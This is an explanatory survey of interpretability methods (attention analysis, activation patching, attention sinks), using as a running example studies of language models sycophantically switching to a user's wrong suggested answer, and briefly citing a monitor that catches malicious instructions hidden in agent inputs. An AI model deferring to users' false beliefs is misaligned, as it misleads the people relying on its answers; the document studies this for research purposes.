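# Which Parts of a Prompt Language Models Use: Evidence from Activation Patching and Attention

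## How information in a prompt reaches a model's answer

A language model computes its answer from the whole prompt, but a few words can determine the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained neural network compute, look for those words by observing a model's internal states while it runs and by changing those states to see whether the answer changes. They sometimes compare models that started from the same weights but respond differently to the same words.

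Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly. A user then adds "I think the answer is B", B being wrong, and the model switches to B. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, put cues of this sort to two versions of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. One was the base model, which has only gone through pretraining on text. The other was the post-trained model, which Google trained further as an assistant. On 207 test items both versions gave the correct answer without the cue, and both read the same plain text. With the cue added, only the base model switched on 100 of these items, and only the post-trained model on 6. (The gap is smaller in some other model families, and in one it seems to run the other way.)

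The post-trained model began as a copy of the base model and has the same layout, but it may process the cue differently. It may store the cue differently when it processes the words, store it the same way but read it less, or read it just as much but reduce its effect on the answer in later layers. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, moves information.

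### From tokens to an answer

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token has a position in the prompt, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then revises the vector at every position. The vector at a given position, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream at that position.

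Each layer does two things. Its attention heads copy information from one position to another. Its feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position by itself: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. An MLP can combine facts that have already arrived at a position, but it cannot fetch one from elsewhere. Both parts add their results to what was there before. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, position *i* passes through layer *l* as

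$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}_i^{l}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. An attention head can therefore read information that a much earlier layer wrote at a distant position. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) bases its account of belief tracking on this property.

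After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, from which the next token is chosen. Since every component only adds to the stream, the logit for "B" is a sum of direct contributions from each head, each MLP and the starting vector, if the final rescaling of the vector is treated as fixed. The sum does not show a component's indirect effects, which come from changing what later components do.

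A model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single token, which it predicts at the last position of the prompt. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, ended their prompts with the unfinished reply "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token had to be a letter. On one item the model chose D, helium. When the user had first said "I believe the answer is (B)", it chose B, hydrogen. The token at the last position is part of a stock phrase and contains nothing about helium or hydrogen, so the information that decides between them has to come from earlier positions.

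Information in a prompt can only travel forwards, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. This restriction is called causal masking. Armstrong (2026) used it in *Written Once, Read Differently* to compare pairs of conversations that were identical except for one token, the model's own earlier reply, which was "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. The internal states are identical before that reply, so any later difference must start at that token and can reach later positions only through attention. Similarly, a cue placed after a question can affect the states at its own positions and later ones, but not those at the question's positions.

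### Where a head looks and what it carries

For a head at position *i*, and any position *j* that it may read, the calculation runs

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O$$

The four matrices *W* are learned in training, and the formula omits the adjustment that models make for token order. The vector *x<sub>i</sub>W<sub>Q</sub>* is the query and *x<sub>j</sub>W<sub>K</sub>* is the key. Their dot product, divided by the square root of their dimension *d<sub>h</sub>*, gives a score for each position *j*. The head then converts the scores into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. Finally, it computes the weighted sum of the value vectors *x<sub>j</sub>W<sub>V</sub>*, multiplies it by *W<sub>O</sub>* and adds the result to the residual stream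 at *i*.

Because a head's attention weights sum to one, more weight on one position leaves less for the others. If a head can attend to three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a cue whose token scores 3 gives the cue a weight of 0.64 and lowers the first position's weight to 0.24, although that position's score is unchanged. A cue can therefore reduce how much other information contributes to a head's output, as well as add its own.

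The first two steps use only the query and key matrices, which determine the positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices determine what information it moves from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stressed that these two operations are separable. They described a thought experiment in which one runs a model, records every attention pattern, and runs the model again with those patterns imposed. In a toy model without MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. This linearity doesn't hold in real models, which have MLPs, but a researcher can still record patterns in one run and impose them in another without intervening on the information being moved.

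Where heads attend and what information they move are less cleanly separated across several layers. A head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, which earlier heads have already changed, so the information an early head moves can affect where a later head attends.

### The KV cache

The model computes the first token of its answer at the last prompt position, which passes through all the layers and reads the keys and values of the positions before it. The model then appends each new token to the text and continues from there. The keys and values at earlier positions cannot change, because those positions never read later ones, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Each new position computes its own query and reads the stored keys and values, which is the only way the earlier text reaches it.

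Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used the cache to study where changes in a model's behavior arise after fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. The change may already be present in the keys and values that the model stores while processing the prompt. Alternatively, these may be much the same as before, and the change may arise while the model generates its answer. The standard picture of a cache with separate entries for each token does not apply to every layer. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the three models they studied, 24 of the 32 attention layers use linear attention, which combines information from earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. Researchers therefore cannot extract a single token's record from those layers as they could from an ordinary cache.

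### Four meanings of "attends to"

The statement that a model attends to the cue can make any of four claims:

1. Some head gives the cue's position a large weight in its attention pattern.
2. The cue is decodable: a probe, meaning a simple classifier that takes internal states as its input, can recover which option the user named.
3. The cue changes the answer.
4. The cue changes the answer through a particular head, so that blocking or replacing what this head writes undoes the change.

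Attention weights are often poor evidence of which parts of a prompt affect the answer. Many transformers put a large share of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is, a pattern known as the attention sink. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so a large weight has little effect if that vector is tiny or points in a direction that later layers do not respond to. A head can also carry information from a cue without giving the cue's own position any weight. This happens when an earlier head has copied the information into the residual stream at a later position, such as a punctuation mark, and the second head attends to that position.

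*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) separated whether information can be decoded from whether the model uses it, on a task where the correct computation is known. The researchers trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket has to match the most recent unclosed opening one. A probe could recover nesting depth from the residual stream, yet deleting that information did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random link. A deletion test covers only the place where the information is deleted, however, and when the researchers intervened on queries and keys instead, they found that depth helps to compute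 where the attention head looks.

Full-sized models show similar gaps between the information that can be decoded from them and the information that affects their output. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a Gemma-2 model to agree with users in a warm, ingratiating or conflict-avoiding way. Probes distinguished the three without error from layer 14 on, but removing the distinguishing directions at layer 18 had little effect on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between concepts could be decoded in all four models tested, but the directions used to decode them often had only a weak effect on the words Qwen3 14B predicted.

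The third claim is the easiest to check, since a researcher can delete the cue and run the model again. Testing the fourth requires changing the model's internal states, usually by activation patching, which replaces a state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Chen and colleagues used this method to find a small set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that bring a user's stated opinion to the last position. Disabling them removed most of the model's unwarranted agreement and reduced accuracy only slightly. Different heads were responsible when the user named no option and just asked "Are you sure?", so even a well-supported claim about a head is established only for the kinds of prompt tested.

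A failed test of one head or set of heads does not refute the third claim either, because other heads may do the same job. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), for example, putting clean states into the identified heads restored the original behaviour at 70 billion parameters, but knocking out the same heads no longer showed that the model needed them.

### Two ways for models to share components

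Models trained from the same base model have corresponding components. Developers usually pretrain a base model once and then train it further in stages, saving a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each. The Tulu-3 models, for example, started from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base and were trained first on example conversations, then on preferences between answers, and then with reinforcement learning. Meta made its own assistant from the same base. In all these checkpoints, head 24 of layer 17 descends from the same original head. Its input and output vectors have the same number of dimensions in each checkpoint, and they had the same meaning before the further training. A researcher can therefore take a state or an attention pattern from one checkpoint and put it into another. This exchange is well defined, although training may have changed what the head does.

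Separately trained models can share components only in the sense that some of their heads behave alike. Chen and colleagues found a similar two-step mechanism in models from Meta, Mistral and Google, in which the opinion arrives first and the model chooses its answer some layers later. Pandey compared twelve models from five laboratories and found in each a set of heads that respond both to false statements and to users who assert something false. The location and number of these heads vary between model families.

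States do not transfer directly between such models, even when their vectors have the same number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The axes are therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect separate training runs to produce the same ones. The evidence of sharing between these models is that the same experiment gives similar results in each.

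### Encoding, selection and readout

Two checkpoints with a common base can differ at three stages between a cue and an answer. The first is encoding, the content a model writes into its states as it processes the prompt. After "I think the answer is B", one checkpoint may represent a firm assertion and the other a casual remark. The second is selection, how much weight attention heads put on the cue's position. Given the same content, one checkpoint's heads may put more weight there because their queries and keys match more strongly. The third is readout, which covers everything after the information has arrived, from later heads and MLPs to the unembedding. One checkpoint may turn the user's opinion into a higher logit for B while the other suppresses its effect.

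In a readout failure, a model would represent the right answer internally but give the wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures such cases by taking how often a linear probe recovers the answer that the evidence supports and subtracting how often the model's own "Yes" or "No" matches that answer. A large difference shows that the information was present, but not whether later layers could have used it in that form, just as decoding bracket depth did not show that depth drove the answer.

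Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B show how hard it can be to trace a difference between models to one of the three places. They have the same base weights but different post-training, and Pandey found that the newer model was about ten times less prone to agree with users' false beliefs. In the older model, 57 of the 72 heads most active when a user is wrong were also among the 72 most active on false statements, compared with 51 in the newer model. This overlap is evidence against the idea that further training dismantled the mechanism. But Pandey ranked heads by how much their output changes, and a head's output depends on both its attention pattern and the content it reads. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show whether the newer model selects different information or uses the information it selects differently.

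The three labels also depend on which head a researcher examines. Suppose a head in layer 10 copies the user's "B" to the token that closes the user's turn, and a head in layer 20 reads it from there to the last position. The layer-10 head's attention to the "B" is selection when the researcher examines that head, but part of how the model encoded the prompt when the researcher examines the layer-20 head. If post-training changes the attention pattern in layer 10, a researcher who examines only layer 20 will find identical attention patterns but different content.

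## What attention weights show without intervention

A transformer computes its attention weights on every run, so a researcher can record them without changing anything in the model. The weights show which positions each head attended to and how strongly. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the weights also show which words determined the model's answer, and some recent comparisons of base and post-trained models depend on whether they do.

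### How researchers measure attention

The basic quantity is the weight that one head at one position puts on one earlier position. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 such weights for every pair of positions, too many to read one by one. Researchers therefore add up the weights on all the tokens of a cue and often average the result over heads, layers or both.

Averaging attention weights across the heads in a layer can hide large differences between them. If one head in a layer of 32 puts a weight of 0.9 on the cue and each of the others puts 0.01, the average is about 0.04, the same as if every head put 0.04 there. In the first case, a single head may be carrying the cue's content towards the answer, but this can't be seen from the average.

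A raw weight also depends on the length of the prompt, since in a longer text a head divides the same total among more positions. A common correction divides the observed weight by what the cue would receive if the head read every position equally:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j\in S} a_{ij}}{|S|/n}$$

Here *S* is the set of the cue's positions and *n* is the number of positions the head can read. If a head split its attention evenly across a 200-token prompt, a two-token cue would get a total weight of 0.01, so a measured weight of 0.03 gives an attention ratio of 3.

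Real heads rarely split their weight evenly, though. Suppose a head puts half its weight on the first token, as many do, and divides the rest equally. The ratio for the cue is then about 0.5, even though the cue gets as much weight as every other token after the first. Unless the researcher leaves the first token out of the calculation, a ratio below 1 is weak evidence that a model avoids a cue.

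### Why a large weight can have little effect

The attention sink, the concentration of attention on the first token, is large. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model received 46.7% of attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that it received almost 80% of attention on a typical prompt in Llama 405B.

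The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when the text contains nothing relevant to that head, so the weight has to go somewhere harmless. Barbero and colleagues examined a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. Of the value vectors they plotted, the start token's was the smallest and the apostrophe's was the largest. The head therefore writes almost nothing by default, which they call an "approximate no-op".

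*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually small keys and values at the first token. Heads attend to it anyway because its key points in nearly the same direction as their queries. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early MLPs greatly enlarge the internal state at certain tokens, and the model's normalization step then maps these states to nearly the same vector regardless of the prompt. The sink's key is therefore almost constant, so attention to it reveals little about the prompt's content.

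The sink still serves a purpose, because weight on it keeps down the weight on everything else. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start token from Gemma 7B's input, attention spread more evenly over the text, and changing a single word ("greatest" to "best") disturbed the states at other positions much more. Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether the sink's content is empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process images as well as text, cites an analysis in which the sink holds global information that shapes the output.

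Sinks vary with a model's design, which complicates comparisons. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that can shrink a head's output directly, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, did not reproduce that drop in models of about one million parameters, which may be too small. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes another remedy, a learned sink separate from the text, but the first real token still received much of the attention in some heads. Sinks also need not be at the start. In the translation model NLLB-200, they fall on language tags and punctuation, and *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends filtering out such tokens before using attention weights for any analysis.

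Even for tokens that are not attention sinks, a head's output depends on the values as well as the attention weights. A weight of 0.8 on a value that would raise the logit for B by 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.05 on a value that would raise it by 4 contributes 0.2. Heads' outputs can also cancel, because they are added to the same residual stream. If two heads attend strongly to "I think the answer is B", and one raises the logit for B by 2 while the other lowers it by 2, together they have no direct effect on the answer.

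### The dispute of 2019

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with models simpler than today's. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studied BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions and keep one state per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted sum of these states, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Papers of the time often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

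Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which estimate how much the output responds to a small change in a word, and with the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for deletion; on newsgroup posts, both were around 0.1. With a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that a BiLSTM's states mix in information from surrounding words, so weight on a word's state is not really weight on the word. The same concern applies to transformers, whose states mix information at every layer.

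They also tested whether different attention weights would change the prediction. They shuffled the weights while holding the states fixed, and the output often barely changed. Then they searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that kept the prediction nearly the same. For one negative review, the model had put its weight on "waste". An alternative put it on "was", and the predicted score was 0.01 both times. Exceptions included hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

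Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a trained model computes its weights with components that learned together with the rest, whereas Jain and Wallace had shuffled or searched for new weights separately for each text, detached from those components. No actual model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own:

- They trained models whose attention was fixed to equal weights. On two news datasets these did about as well as the originals (0.960 against 0.964 on one, on a score where 1 is perfect), so those datasets could not decide the question: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
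- They retrained the same model from eight random starting points. On some of the diabetes data the weights varied widely between runs, which makes the alternatives found by search less striking.
- They gave the original weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. It did better with these than with equal weights or with weights it learned itself.
- They trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked, though the weights could not move as far as in the earlier search. Given to the simple network, the new weights were usually poor guides: on film reviews its score fell from 0.905 to 0.700.

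Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the low correlations. They also conceded that very different weights can accompany the same predictions, and advised caution to anyone seeking the one faithful account of a model's decision. They defended a weaker claim, that trained weights hold information about which words are useful for a task. Both papers can be right about this. The concession about differing weights matters more than the weaker claim for finding the cause of a particular answer.

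### From averages to individual heads

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how the field moved from displaying attention to intervening on heads. Researchers still use attention weights, however. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used interventions to find out which heads' weights are informative. They masked random parts of the context, measured how much the probability of the model's response changed, and fitted one coefficient per head so that a weighted sum of attention predicted the change. They fitted the coefficients on 2,000 examples, each masked 32 times. On new texts, the method needed no masking and predicted each part's influence on the response about as well as methods that mask each text many times. It worked even for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over heads did badly.

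In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four small models, which gave these tokens 16–24% more attention. Two models showed no effect, one showed preliminary signs of harm, and in the fourth gains and losses roughly cancelled. But they confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the benefits they failed to find were at longer distances. Changing all heads together also provides little evidence about any particular head.

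### Repetition priming in base and instruct models

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) used attention weights to compare base models with their post-trained ("instruct") versions. They tested 15 models from five families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model classified nouns as living or nonliving, and each of 182 target words appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. Ren and Wang subtracted the log-probability of the wrong label from that of the correct one, and defined priming as the increase in this difference since the word's first appearance. In the other task, models completed sentences that only weakly suggested the missing word, and priming was the increase in that word's log-probability.

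In the classification task, priming by a word's fourth appearance was between +5.04 and +6.89 in all seven base models, regardless of how many words came between appearances. In the eight instruct models, it ranged from +3.80 to −4.14, and in most of them it shrank as the gap grew. Among the Qwen 2.5 instruct models, priming fell steadily with size, from +3.78 at 1.5 billion parameters to −4.14 at 14 billion, where repeating a word made the model worse at classifying it.

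To look for the cause, Ren and Wang summed the attention from the last token to earlier occurrences of the target word, averaged it over heads, and divided it by the amount expected if attention were split evenly. This ratio was consistently above 1 in base models, and it varied more in instruct models but was above 1 in most of them. More attention to earlier occurrences correlated with more priming in base models, but in instruct models the correlation was below 0.12 in absolute value and not significant. Ren and Wang concluded that both kinds of model retrieve the earlier occurrence but differ in how they use it downstream.

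The ratios are evidence against the simplest alternative, that instruct models in general no longer attend to repeated words, but they don't establish that retrieval is unchanged. Two models can have equal averages even if different heads read the repeated words, or the same heads read different content from them. The largest Qwen instruct models, including the one where priming reversed most strongly, attended to earlier occurrences less than an even split of attention predicts, so selection had apparently changed there too. Ren and Wang acknowledge that post-training may begin to suppress retrieval at that size. A stronger attention sink on the first token could also lower the ratio, since their description of the ratio mentions no correction for that token, although base models of the same sizes kept elevated ratios.

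The weak correlations are hard to interpret. If some heads use the earlier occurrence to support the answer and others use it to oppose the answer, average attention can be unrelated to priming even though all of these heads matter. The ratio may also cover the wrong positions. In the classification task, each earlier word is followed by its label, and a head could get all the information it needs from the label. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier labels with dots, base models kept only about 15% of their priming, and seven of the eight instruct models showed interference. The labels evidently matter a great deal, and attention to the repeated word does not measure how much a model uses the labels. A correlation also does not show whether attention causes the answer, because some heads' attention partly reflects an answer the model has already computed.

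Ren and Wang did add an intervention in two model pairs. They ranked heads by how well attention to earlier occurrences predicted priming, and disabled the top ten:

| Model | Priming, intact | Top ten heads disabled | Ten random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | +6.89 | +2.62 | +6.12 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | +2.05 | +1.97 | +2.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | +5.52 | +1.84 | +5.21 |
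| Qwen 2.5 7B instruct | +2.31 | +2.14 | +2.25 |

This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to priming in the base models, but much weaker evidence for the instruct models. The ranking relies on an association that was close to zero in the instruct models, so it may have picked heads that have little to do with repetition. A fairer test would disable the base model's ten heads in its instruct version, where the corresponding heads exist. The downstream account may well be right, at least for the smaller models, but the attention data also fit several other accounts.

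### What a head does on ordinary text

According to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an attention head's behaviour over the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The paper presents an Anthropic tool that displays a head's attention over a broad sample of text. In Claude Haiku 3.5, a head known for measuring line width also linked the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Another head, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, had no such questions among its strongest examples and seemed to help repeat relevant context in general.

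Their most instructive case is a head in the middle layers that attends mostly between places, people and teams. The examples were puzzling at first because the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In another text, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

The first example suggested that the head attends to items that don't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities in 98% of the sentences. The head's query and key matrices account for this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar (a cosine similarity of 0.17 on average), but the country's query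 and its cities' keys point in opposing directions (−0.47). For cities in other countries, the similarity is near zero.

The attention to "a" still needed explaining. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and the only other country it mentioned was Ivory Coast. Luger and colleagues broke the attention score down into the features behind it, using a technique related to the one in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), and found information about Zambia at the position of "a". An earlier head had put it there by attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, well above Zambia's figure but far below the original, so the rule is only a partial explanation. Many of the head's other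 examples did not clearly fit the rule, and Luger and colleagues describe the head as only partially understood.

A researcher who counted the attention on Zambia-related words would have missed this link. The experiments explain much about where this head attends, but they did not measure how its output affects the model's answers.

### Hypotheses and monitoring

Observation is most useful for deciding what to test. It takes little compute and can cover far more text than anyone could run interventions on. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version of HeadVis that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Even a single example can be enough to suggest a test. The oddity about the Nets was visible in one example, and it gave Luger and colleagues a precise prediction about cities to check.

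Attention weights are also useful for monitoring because they are available while a system runs. *AgentWatcher* (2026) uses them to find which part of an AI agent's context drove an action, in order to catch malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Some tokens in such an instruction draw little attention while punctuation draws a lot, so the method keeps a stretch of surrounding text instead of relying on single tokens. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the separate weights of every head to predict how much the output would change if a region of an image were blocked. Such a monitor can be useful even if it is wrong about the mechanism, as long as its predictions hold up when someone removes the suspected text.

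Such predictions depend on the model on which researchers calibrated them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their coefficients separately for each model, and each coefficient reflects everything the model does with a head's output afterwards. If post-training left every attention pattern intact but made later layers reduce the influence of a user's opinion, coefficients from the base model would still predict the original influence. Because the two models would have identical attention patterns, researchers would have to change the prompt or an internal state to see that the models respond to the opinion differently.

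## How activation patching tests which part of a prompt matters

Activation patching can show where in a model a cue changes the answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies a state from one run into the other, and measures how far the answer moves. (Other names for the method are interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal tracing, though some researchers reserve these for particular versions of it.)

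### Three runs and a score

Take an invented example. One prompt reads "The office is in Rome. The warehouse is in Oslo. The office is in the city of". The other has the cities exchanged: "The office is in Oslo. The warehouse is in Rome. The office is in the city of". Both contain the same words and differ only in which building is in which city, so the model should continue one with "Rome" and the other with "Oslo". The experiment takes three runs:

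1. Run the model on the "Rome" prompt and save its internal states. This is the donor run.
2. Run the model on the "Oslo" prompt and record its output. This is the recipient run.
3. Run the model on the "Oslo" prompt again, but overwrite one state with the saved one, for example the residual stream at the last position after layer 16. The later layers then compute as usual from the new value.

The researcher repeats step 3 for every state of interest. To score the result, most researchers use the logit difference, the logit of the donor's answer minus that of the recipient's answer:

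$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\text{Oslo})$$

Recovery is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose LD is 3 in the donor run, −2 in the recipient run and 2 after patching. Recovery is then (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8, so replacing this one state moved the output most of the way from "Oslo" to "Rome".

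In this example the model slightly prefers Rome regardless of the prompt, since 3 is further from zero than −2. A constant preference like this cancels out in the formula because it adds the same amount to all three values of LD. Such preferences can be large. Nanda found in *Attribution Patching* that GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, has a built-in preference of about 1 logit for "John" over "Mary", on a task where the total difference is about 3.

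### A grid of positions and layers

A common first experiment patches the residual stream at one position and one layer at a time. For the office example, the results in a 32-layer model might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

| Position | Before layer 1 | After layer 8 | After layer 16 | After layer 24 | After layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
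| Second city | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second "office" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Final "of" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Many of the results at the grid's outer edge are guaranteed. Before layer 1, the state at "of" is the same in both runs, so replacing it changes nothing. After layer 32, the model computes its next token from the last position alone, so recovery must be 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else. The middle of the grid is the informative part, because the effect moves there from the city word to the final position. Between layers 8 and 24, attention heads copy the information about the office's city to the end of the prompt. After that, the state at the city word no longer matters, because no later layer uses it.

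Some values fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because patching only one city puts both buildings in the same city. Patching the first city before layer 1 is equivalent to editing the recipient prompt to put both buildings in Rome. Oslo is then no longer in the text, so the model may favour Rome even more than it did in the donor run. Patching the second city puts both buildings in Oslo, which has the opposite effect.

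Nanda reports a grid of this kind for GPT-2 small. The two prompts were "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model completes with "Mary", and the same sentence with Mary as the giver. In the early layers, patching had an effect only at the position of the giver's name. At layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position without passing through any position in between.

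A grid shows where the model holds the information that distinguishes the prompts, but not how the model uses it. Nanda points out that two different mechanisms would fit these results. The model might detect at the second "John" that the name is repeated, and copy that information to the end. Or it might copy the name itself to the end and only then compare it with the earlier names. To tell these apart, a researcher has to patch smaller parts, such as the output of a single head, or choose other prompts.

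### The contrast defines the question

A patch can only reveal states that differ between the two runs. The choice of the second prompt therefore decides what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome":

- Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model represents the language of the prompt.
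- Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it represents the landmark and recalls facts about it.
- Extending the prompt to ask for the city in one run and the country in the other finds what determines which fact about the landmark it recalls.

The drawback of this precision is that patching misses whatever the prompts share. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not find the components that recognize a political leader or those that make the answer a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

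If one prompt contains the cue "I think the answer is B" and the other contains "I think the answer is C", patching will find where the model keeps track of which option the user named. It will miss an attention head that responds to any opinion, regardless of the option named. To find that head, a researcher needs a second prompt with a neutral sentence in place of the opinion. The replacement should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

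The results can depend even on which word in a sentence is changed. In GPT-2 small, three heads are known to write the missing name in sentences like the one about the store. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that patching missed most of these heads when they changed only the giver's name in the second clause. When they changed the names in the first clause, almost every variant of the method found all three. They recommend trying several different word changes.

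Two runs may not be comparable even when their token counts match. "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" both have four tokens in GPT-2, but Nanda suspects that the model recognizes one landmark at its last token and the other at its third. Patching a single position may bring in information about the Eiffel Tower or just destroy information about the Colosseum. Either effect raises the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome".

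### From a drug trial to random noise

The idea behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to separate the different ways a treatment produces its effect. A drug may help patients directly, but it may also give them headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects their health too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to language models, with a change of wording in place of the drug and a neuron or attention head in place of the aspirin.

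One study used prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured gender bias as the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". In a worked example, this ratio rose from about 0.14 to 13.1 when the researchers changed "nurse" to "man". To measure how much of the change passes through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has with "man". Patching measures this indirect effect. They also changed the word while holding the neuron at its old value, which measures the direct effect that bypasses the neuron. In GPT-2 small, intervening on the attention weights of 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

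In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues applied the idea to factual knowledge and called it causal tracing. They ran the model on a factual statement, then ran the same statement again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, such as the name of a landmark, so that the model no longer predicted the fact. Researchers usually call the unaltered run "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Meng and colleagues then restored single states from the clean run to see which restored the prediction. The strongest effects came from MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. As a check, they edited facts in the model's weights, and edits aimed at the same place worked best.

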